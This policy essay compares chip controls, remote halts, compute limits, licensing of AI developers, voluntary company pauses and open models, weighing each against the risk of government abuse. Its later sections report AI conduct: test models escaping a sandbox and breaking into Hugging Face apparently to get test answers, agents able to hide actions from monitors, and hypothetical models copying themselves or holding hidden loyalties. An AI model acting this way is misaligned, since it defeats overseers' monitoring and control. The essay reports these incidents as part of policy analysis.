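Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, in *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), compared the emergency provisions in countries' constitutions with what happened after natural disasters. The more advantages those provisions gave the executive, the more people died, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. Basic human rights also suffered more where governments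 could declare an emergency more easily.

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Some of this may be because leaders who already wanted to weaken democracy declared emergencies to do so, or because the crises themselves did damage. The first explanation is consistent with Schneider-Joseph's fear that such a leader would find chip controls ready for use.

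Neither study shows that regulating an industry leads to dictatorship. Their findings apply best to the emergency provisions of a chip regime, and suggest looking closely at how easily someone can invoke those provisions. MIRI's draft would let one official tighten the limits for 30 days without the council's approval. Plan A would let either country stop the chips on its own. The US government needed only a letter to suspend Fable.

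A long agreement also has to guard against abuse by leaders who take office after it is signed. A deal signed in 2029 and lasting until 2040 would cover at least three American presidential terms. If each term had a 5 per cent chance of bringing in a president willing to abuse the controls, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and someone who thinks American democracy is already in decline would choose a higher figure. At 20 per cent a term, the chance of at least one would be almost 49 per cent.

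### Safeguards and what they cost

Whoever designs a remote halt has to decide how many parties must agree to use it. If either of two countries can act alone, one bad leader is enough for abuse. If both must agree, either can block a halt that the world urgently needs. Dividing the authority among more parties reduces both problems. Suppose that each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of wanting an abusive halt at some point, and a 20 per cent chance of refusing a necessary one. If they decide independently, the chances are:

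| Who must agree to a halt | Abusive halt succeeds | Necessary halt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two parties | 19% | 4% |
| Both of two parties | 1% | 36% |
| Any three of five parties | 0.9% | 6% |

These figures are also invented, but the pattern holds for a wide range of similar ones. Requiring three of five keyholders to agree prevents abuse about as well as requiring both of two, and is much less likely to block a necessary halt. The political difficulty is that the United States and China would have to give keys to three other parties and accept that those three could stop their chips. The advantage would disappear if the keyholders were close allies, because their decisions would not be independent.

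Rules that track chips and training, but don't let officials read conversations, would deny them the material most useful for repression, though such rules would miss dangerous uses of permitted models. Sastry and colleagues go further and recommend exempting small-scale computing. They also advise controlling compute only where a problem must be prevented in advance, regularly reviewing the list of controlled hardware, and giving people procedural protections against official decisions. Baker, Heim and colleagues favour several independent methods of verification, so that a state need not rely on any single one. Overlapping methods cost more and give officials more equipment to misuse.

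A narrow statute would define the chips or models it covered, list the permitted reasons for a halt and require published technical evidence. Such a law would have made it harder to suspend Fable under a rule about military intelligence. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. But Congress works slowly, and a definition may be out of date within a year or two. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

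Expiry dates force officials to justify their powers again. Letting everything expire on the same date would be unwise, because a rival could wait for it and companies could prepare to race the next day. Emergency orders could lapse after a few weeks and the agreement after several years. Legislatures may still renew both out of habit, so each renewal should require a recorded vote and an updated explanation of the danger.

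Courts can protect a company only if they act in time. The lawsuit over Fable began 11 days after the order, and the government withdrew the order a week later. A remote halt could do great damage in a day, so a judge would need the power to review it almost immediately and to see secret evidence. This review would sometimes delay an urgently needed halt. It would also do little for people in China, where courts answer to the Communist Party. An agreement with China would therefore have judicial protection on only one side.

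Governments could publish every halt, refused licence and exemption, with the reasons. Outsiders could then see whether officials treated similar companies alike, which they could not do when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Full publication might expose trade secrets or reveal an unrepaired flaw to hackers, so an independent body could see the whole record immediately and the public could see it after a fixed delay.

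Whistleblowers matter most where officials control the records. The bill before Congress would reward people for reporting illegal chip exports, but it is aimed at companies and smugglers. An inspector who saw a colleague copying private conversations would need equally strong protection, and somewhere to report outside the agency and beyond the president's control. Some people who reported this way would be mistaken, or would be spies seeking secrets.

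All these protections can fail if AI replaces the people who are supposed to apply them. *AI-enabled coups* recommends rules on how officials may use AI, audits for hidden loyalties, and wide access to advanced systems so that no small group has them to itself. In a chip regime, the software that authorised a halt would need the same audits, because otherwise someone who had tampered with it could act without any keyholder's consent.

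### Signs that a regime is drifting towards abuse

Outsiders will rarely see an official decide to abuse the controls, but they can watch for changes in how officials use them:

- Officials rely more on private orders to individual companies and less on published rules.
- They justify an order with a law written for a different purpose.
- Licences take longer, or inspections are harsher, for companies that have opposed the government than for similar companies that have not.
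- A government renews emergency measures repeatedly without new evidence or a vote.
- Inspectors who once counted chips begin asking for the contents of conversations.
- Exemptions for armies and intelligence services grow, so that officials have much better AI than the public.
- The government prosecutes whistleblowers, replaces independent auditors or moves several keys under one person's control.

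Any of these can have an innocent explanation. Inspectors may ask for more data because someone has found a new way to cheat, and a private order may protect a secret that hackers could use. The best test is whether officials explain the change afterwards and reverse it once the reason for it is gone. In the Fable case, the government issued a private order, based it partly on a regulation written for a different purpose, and applied it to a company it was already in conflict with. It did withdraw the order after 18 days, but by July Kessler was presenting the same power as something the government could use again.

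## Calculate how long a fixed limit on chips stays effective

Chip rules can avoid affecting most people only while dangerous AI requires thousands of scarce chips. Algorithmic progress reduces that number each year, so a cluster too small to require registration could eventually train a system that governments had meant to prevent.

Governments could then end the limit, keep it even though it had stopped working, or lower it and subject more people to inspection. If officials kept lowering it to achieve its original purpose, a mild regime could become oppressive even if none of them abused it.

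### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that a dangerous training run would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today. The figure is invented, since nobody knows how much compute dangerous AI needs. Now suppose that someone runs sixteen H100s for a year at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. MIRI's draft would leave a cluster of this size unregistered. It would perform

16 × (4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second) × (3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds) = 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

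The dangerous run needs 5,000 times as much. If algorithmic progress divides the compute needed by *r* each year, the cluster catches up after *t* years, when *r*<sup>*t*</sup> = 5,000:

*t* = ln 5,000 ÷ ln *r*.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would start only 80-fold short, so it would catch up sooner:

| Fall in compute needed each year | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until 1,000 H100s are enough |
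|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| 6-fold | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 16-fold | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 60-fold | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The invented figure matters much less than the rate of progress. If the dangerous run took ten times as much compute, the sixteen chips would need only 2.1 more years at the 3-fold rate. Researchers disagree about what the rate is.

The evidence best supports rates of about 3-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 6.3). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with the falling price of running open-weight models with a fixed score on a difficult science test. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, the improvement is 3.2-fold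 a year (90 per cent interval 1.5 to 6.75). That interval alone would put the date for the sixteen chips between 4.5 and 20 years away.

Six-fold is the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which relies on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. It describes its estimates of algorithmic efficiency as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. A faster rate is unsurprising, because test scores reflect everything that improves a finished model, including techniques developers apply after pretraining, the initial stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text.

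The 16-fold and 60-fold rates come from a December 2025 MIRI estimate and are far above the other ranges. Comparisons of finished models can exaggerate how much an isolated developer could achieve, because a small new model may have learned from a larger model's answers. A secret project could also train on an existing model's answers, but this would not take it far beyond the best model available. The two high rates are more useful for testing whether a regime could survive a bad case than as a forecast.

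### Whether a limit would slow the algorithms too

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year. If better algorithms add a 3-fold improvement a year, the combined effect is equivalent to a 15-fold annual increase in compute. Freezing the size of training runs would then remove about 60 per cent of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, and leave the 40 per cent that comes from algorithms. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without larger training runs, and that the improvements would help a small cluster as much as a big one.

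Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt both assumptions. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. They removed well-known innovations from a small model, one or several at a time, and found that together these accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. From other research, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested contributed a further gain of less than 10-fold. They could therefore explain a gain of less than 100-fold on small models.

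Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that matter more as models grow. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. They extrapolated that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, and larger at the amounts they used later. The move to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data made up 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, again on a logarithmic scale.

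A 100-fold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the sixteen H100s would take about 20 years to catch up, instead of 7.8. The real time is probably shorter, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters. Sixteen H100s running for a year supply about two-thirds of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, so a cluster that size could already get much of the benefit of transformers. The results for large models are also extrapolations, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* found little historical evidence that new methods changed how performance grows with scale.

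*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding and illustrates it with a deliberately extreme formula:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *A* and *T* are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* alone changes nothing, but doubling both raises capability to 400. In a world like this, a fixed limit on compute would soon make further algorithmic progress useless. Even AI systems that could do AI research themselves would achieve little until somebody gave them larger training runs.

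The same paper suggests another explanation, which would make a limit less reliable. Researchers may have produced methods that suit large clusters because they expected clusters to keep growing. If governments stopped that growth, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small clusters. The historical data can't easily show which explanation is right, because compute grew throughout the period. The first governments to impose a lasting limit would find out only after they had committed to the limit.

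### Other ways around a limit on training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when they run it, for example by letting it work on a problem for longer or compare several solutions. A limit on training doesn't affect this. Someone with only sixteen chips has little compute for running a model either, so people with lawful access to a large data centre gain the most.

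Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. A model attempts many tasks, and its developers adjust it to favour whatever worked. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, and separate machines can do this without constantly exchanging updates. Some verification proposals rely on slowing the connections between chips, which would therefore hinder reinforcement learning less than it hindered pretraining. Inspectors would have to check how the outputs were used as well as how the chips were connected.

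Small clusters could also share the work through distributed training. The largest successful distributed run that Alexander mentions had a relative scale of 0.1 per cent. A run at 0.1 per cent of the invented danger level would use 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, five times what the sixteen chips supply in a year. If a hundred groups with sixteen H100s each pooled their chips and lost half their efficiency to slow connections, they would start 100-fold short of the dangerous run and catch up in 4.2 years at the 3-fold rate. A hundred groups would have more trouble keeping a secret than one, but a rule applied to each cluster separately would miss them.

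As hardware gets cheaper, regulators have to consider more people. If computing power kept getting 30 per cent cheaper each year, the price of sixteen H100s' worth of capacity would fall from about $500,000 to $31,000 in 7.8 years, which a small business or a determined hobbyist could afford. A cap on chip production would slow this fall by keeping chips scarce. But one reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects unconventional analogue computers to become at least a million times more efficient than today's chips at the same work, and to start spreading between 2030 and 2035. That would close the whole 5,000-fold gap at once. The prediction depends on laboratory devices working at scale, and they often don't. If it came true, though, negotiators would have to rewrite any treaty that defines an AI chip by today's designs.

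### Smuggled chips

Recent smuggling gives some idea of how many chips could escape tighter restrictions. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist conclude that smuggling has probably been large enough to undermine American export controls significantly. Using public evidence and a probabilistic model, they estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024.

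If each of those chips were equivalent to one H100, 10,000 would be 0.06 per cent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted for its 2026 report, and 300,000 would be about 1.8 per cent. The shares would have been larger in 2024, when the world had far fewer chips. Although these chips got past an American rule, inspectors from a joint regime might have found many of them in ordinary Chinese data centres.

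Documented cases involve far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. At $40,000 each, that would be around 335 H100s. The larger estimates, such as the CNAS range, depend heavily on modelling.

American officials may also know where smuggled chips are even when they failed to stop them from arriving. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) reports an official's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in breach of export controls. The official said the United States believed the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but was unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them. If this unproven claim is true, it supports Plan A's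 assumption that large sites are hard to hide, but it also shows how poorly rules on sales can work alone.

### Secret projects under Plan A

Scott Alexander's summary implies that investigators would miss 1.5 per cent of existing chips. But in Plan A's own text, as Hamamoto reports in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), each country is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent. Investigators can't initially trace about 1 per cent of sales to a final location, but satellite images later help them find half of those chips.

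A supplement covers the case where China prepares well and begins diverting chips a year before the deal. A passage quoted in the discussion of *additional research for plan a* gives an 80 per cent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 per cent for the share of the world's AI compute that China could acquire without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. Alexander's 1.5 per cent is just above the pessimistic end of that range. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors would find the project later.

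That many chips could complete the hypothetical 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in under three weeks. Plan A's claim to safety therefore depends on dangerous AI needing much more compute than that, including enough for years of experiments, and on inspectors having time to notice a secret project. A member of the team estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal.

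If algorithms kept improving 3-fold a year and the secret project could use every improvement, it would close that 30-fold gap in 3.1 years. If dangerous AI needed a further 100-fold increase, the project would take 7.3 years. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's calculation as "somewhere north of a decade", which would be hard to reach if algorithms improved at their usual rate. Plan A reaches it partly by steering companies towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, since a secret project can copy a published method but not a data centre. One breakthrough could undo this. The critique *AI 2040* recounts that, in the scenario, a public discovery about how AI could keep learning after release would be "a huge gift" to any secret project.

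The team estimates about a 10 per cent chance that such a project would produce AI better than the top human experts before 2040 without being detected. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China could gain from cheating even if its project never got that far, because the deal would slow the United States in the meantime. This is a reason to expect more attempts, but it doesn't make each attempt more likely to succeed.

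The team thinks the limit is much more likely to fail through political collapse than through hidden chips, and gives about a 50 per cent chance that the deal will dissolve or weaken significantly before 2040. If that risk were spread evenly from 2029, it would be about 6 per cent a year, and a thirty-year agreement would have only a 15 per cent chance of lasting intact. An agreement that survived its first few years might become more stable, as governments came to trust the inspections and companies adapted.

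### What governments could do as the limit weakens

Governments could face a lot of pressure to tighten a rule like the one in MIRI's draft, which sets a ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. To keep the permitted level of capability the same at the 3-fold rate, they would have to lower the ceiling to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> after five years and 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> after ten. A single H100 could do that last amount of computation in twelve hours, and a gaming card with a third of its power would need a day and a half. At 1.5-fold a year, the ceiling would still be about 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> after ten years, which would take one H100 more than a year.

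Governments might not need to tighten the rule immediately, because the draft's initial ceiling is well below the compute used to train the most capable models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which people can already download, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. They chose a low ceiling because nobody knows where the danger begins, and they expect models trained at that ceiling to become more capable, perhaps much more, even before the agreement takes effect. They would let governments change the thresholds afterwards.

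Governments could avoid ever smaller limits by treating the regime as temporary and using the time for safety research. Alexander wants them to finish within a decade or two, before dangerous AI can be trained on hardware a university might own. Once it can be, he thinks, rivals could no longer check each other, and stopping progress entirely might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of the economy. He also argues that a long delay leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics. But alignment research might not be finished by the deadline. Governments would then face the same choice again, with less time and probably with more people owning better hardware.

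They could instead restrict research, as MIRI's draft would from the start. This could keep a hardware limit effective for much longer, and would affect far fewer people than inspecting home computers. But those people would have to accept official control of their work, possibly for decades.

Governments could instead allow research to continue and monitor smaller and smaller machines. Alexander's comparison with ordinary industrial regulation would then no longer apply, because the rules would cover anyone with a good computer. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog already thinks Plan A would give the American and Chinese governments "real-time universal monitoring of all compute", and finds this at least as frightening as superintelligence. The description overstates what Plan A proposes for phones and laptops, but it would fit a regime that tried to hold the same limit on capability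 for several decades while algorithms improved 3-fold a year.

A temporary regime is the least dangerous of these for political freedom, provided it ends. A treaty could make that more likely by permanently setting the minimum size of cluster that inspectors may register. Registering computers in people's homes would then require a new treaty, and every legislature that had to ratify it would need to vote again. But if someone discovered a dangerous method that ran on a smaller cluster, inspectors would have no power to look for it until governments agreed to change the treaty.

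## Compare with rules on AI developers and voluntary pauses

Instead of restricting chips, a government could regulate the few companies that train the most capable models. Officials would need to know what OpenAI or Google was building, but not who owned each chip, and they would have no reason to inspect home computers. The rules could be as mild as requiring companies to publish a safety plan, which would hardly slow AI, or as strict as requiring them to get permission before training, which would give officials some of the power that critics fear from chip controls.

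### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who act as whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups both with Illinois's SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, the California and New York laws exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, though start-ups dispute that this frees them from the extra work.

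These laws give officials little power. They can fine a company for hiding a danger, but a company that discloses one can keep training. Disclosure slows AI only if customers, employees or legislators react to it.

The European Union's AI Act is stronger. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers matter most once a company wants to sell in Europe, so a developer in California could postpone its European release and meanwhile use the model for its own research.

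### Permission before training or release

In June 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that disclosure was no longer enough. According to The Decoder, he wanted qualified outsiders to test models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw a model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Alex Amadori objected on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI that restricting the release of powerful AI comes too late, and that governments must restrict its development worldwide. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how a misaligned model could start running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or corrupt the training of its successor, long before its release.

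Amodei has since moved towards this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but outlines a law that would cover companies' internal work. According to Barkha Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could forbid either. That would amount to a licence. A regulator could also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. This would put the burden of proof on the developer rather than the regulator.

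Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that judging models one by one will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes their warning of "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. The same uncertainty is a problem for freedom, because officials must use their judgement where science can't settle whether a model is safe, and a president could press them to approve a friend's model and refuse a critic's. A very strict standard would leave less room for favouritism, but only because almost no model would pass.

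Amodei's law would also include a speed limit. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop an even more powerful one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. How much difference a wait makes depends on how fast companies would otherwise go. Suppose that work on each generation starts only when the wait for the previous one ends. The number of generations a year would be 365 ÷ (days of work + days of waiting):

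| Days of work per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |

The figures for days of work are invented. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, would slow progress most if AI made research much faster, because it would limit each company to about five generations a year. Yet 3.5 generations a year is still much faster than 2.0. This supports Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI, whom Common Dreams quotes as complaining that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Companies could also make each generation a bigger leap, or keep older models working on the next one during the wait.

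A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Within the United States, this could slow dangerous AI as much as MIRI's treaty would, as long as only a few easily identified companies could afford the largest training runs. To catch anyone else, the government would have to look for large clusters of chips.

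### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator who relies on a company's own account of its work is easy to mislead. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a permanent team of outsiders roughly the access an employee has. The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. He compared these outsiders to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

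Six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, started work at Anthropic in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that publishing some safety information would help attackers or competitors, so the company lets outsiders read the evidence and report their conclusions. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove passages only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. The team generally can't see customers' data, conversations with lawyers or the models' architecture.

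OpenAI's arrangement is weaker. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

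Outsiders can find flaws that a company has missed. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research discovered one that OpenAI's AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified the repairs. Six people also can't read everything a large company produces. A security specialist in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* points out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, backed by decades of practice.

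Evaluators cannot order anyone to stop, so by themselves they barely slow AI. They matter more for verifying what companies do, because a company is more likely to hold back if it can trust reports that its rivals are holding back too. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators' work may have little effect if companies ignore the findings.

### The White House accord

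President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. A committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings.

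The one-page accord does not say what level of danger should stop a training run. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. Trump called this "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord therefore gives the state almost no new power to abuse, but it lets six of the richest firms in the industry decide what counts as safe. It probably encouraged OpenAI's agreements with evaluators, which the company presented as keeping its promises under the accord.

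Binding federal rules may come later. A government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, the new Democratic majority in Congress makes a law more likely, but Trump could veto it.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Voluntary pauses were hypothetical until this year. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in a closed environment when they found flaws in its systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They apparently expected to find the answers to their tests there. The break-in was the background to the first of these interruptions:

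| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next frontier model |
| For how long | Two weeks | 11 days | At least six weeks, until January |
| What prompted it | Safety concerns after the July break-in | A research model gained limited internet access | Higher security and alignment standards, with no incident |
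| What went on | Smaller training runs | Security tests, in which AI agents tried to escape | Smaller research projects |

In August OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports OpenAI's estimate that the stricter monitoring would need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI's test agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these flaws during the September pause and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

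Anthropic moved more than 100 extra employees to safety work during its delay, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if the results were not good enough by January. It also held back some general releases and limited the internal use of one model. But customers saw little sign of a slowdown. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

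These pauses are good evidence that companies will stop for a few weeks to repair a specific weakness, sometimes accepting real losses, but weak evidence that they would stop for a year. A company that paused for six weeks every year and never made up the time would lose about 12 per cent of its progress (6 ÷ 52), whereas freezing the size of training runs might remove about 60 per cent.

Developers' promises to pause have proved easy to withdraw. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The November delay is consistent with this weaker policy, because by then Anthropic was one of the two strongest developers. It is unknown whether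 Anthropic would also delay if it were in third place.

In a July letter quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone, and asked the US government to support developing tools for slowing together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already designed a scheme for this in *Coordinated pausing*. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop the relevant work and other developers would pause similar projects. They would resume only after putting precautions in place. But rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law. Amodei accepts that some coordination would need government support.

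### The case for this route, and what it leaves exposed

Rules on developers are less dangerous to most people's freedom than control of the world's chips. They bind a handful of companies that can afford lawyers and attract reporters. They don't require anyone to register a computer or let officials shut one down remotely. An agency that can block a model still has great power over its developer, as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed, but the company can resist. Its power also covers only the models on its list, so a government could not use it to deprive a whole country of computing.

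This advantage is smaller if the rules have to be backed by chip controls, and Amodei thinks they do. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chinese companies are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, according to Mathur. If each generation takes six months of work, a 75-day wait per generation would delay American companies by about 107 days a year. At their present pace, Chinese companies would then close a six-month lead in about 1.7 years and a twelve-month lead in about 3.4.

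Amodei's answer is to slow China too, by denying it chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei asks for three bills in the November essay: the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. So the best-known plan for regulating developers also restricts hardware. It is still much milder than Plan A, since under it no foreign government could halt American chips.

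Regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees, is a serious danger here because the companies know far more than anyone else about their models. Charlie Bullock, of the policy institute LawAI, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but judges Anthropic by its lobbying. He says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted was an industry draft in October. Common Dreams reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

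In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha defends Dario Amodei's sincerity by pointing out that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. That is a fair reply about his motives, but rules proposed sincerely can still help incumbents. A company worth a trillion dollars can pay for months of testing more easily than a new competitor can, and a joint pause would tend to preserve the ranking that existed when it began.

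Secrecy is harder to deal with. Someone planning to seize power with AI might never release the model he meant to use, and current evaluators are mainly looking for other problems. Apollo will check whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, but a model that a chief executive had secretly trained to obey only him would be doing what its developer intended. At Anthropic, METR lacks access to customers' data, which could make it hard to notice a government using a model against its opponents. Chip inspectors would have the same problem unless they examined what the models did.

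### Rules that would also limit power concentration

Evaluators would be most useful against a coup if they checked for hidden loyalties and could see who had access to unreleased models and what those people used them for. They would need to report to several bodies, because the plotters could control a single agency. Whistleblower protection would be easy to add because it needs no new inspectors, and it covers abuses that nobody thought to list. It would work best if it also covered employees who report secret instructions from a government.

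Limiting how quickly developers can use AI to build better AI could also help. If the limit applied to every leading developer, including any the government ran, it would make it harder for one company to pull far ahead before competitors or legislators noticed. Letting states keep their own laws would prevent a captured federal agency from having final authority. Keeping companies liable for harm would let courts act even where regulators had approved a model.

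Licensing could make a dystopia more or less likely. If the tests were public and applied equally, and a refused company could appeal quickly, licensing could stop a reckless leading company without favouring any of its rivals. If officials could decide each case privately, licensing would give the president a veto over who had the best AI. The costs should also be low enough for smaller companies to enter. Unlike Plan A's duty to publish research, none of these rules would force companies to share their methods, so even a well-regulated industry could end up with only two or three firms at the front.

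## Compare with open models and stronger defences

Some people who fear the concentration of power expect powerful AI to spread whatever governments do. They would keep it in many hands and make society harder to attack, rather than restrict chips or developers. Officials would gain few new powers, and no company would have the best technology to itself. But this approach does less than any other to slow AI. It also assumes that open models spread power and that defences can keep up with attacks, and either assumption could be wrong even if the other is right.

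### The case against trying to stop the spread

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that "nonproliferation" policies, which limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, need ever harsher enforcement as training gets cheaper. Examples of these policies include chip export controls, licences to train models and bans on open-weight models.

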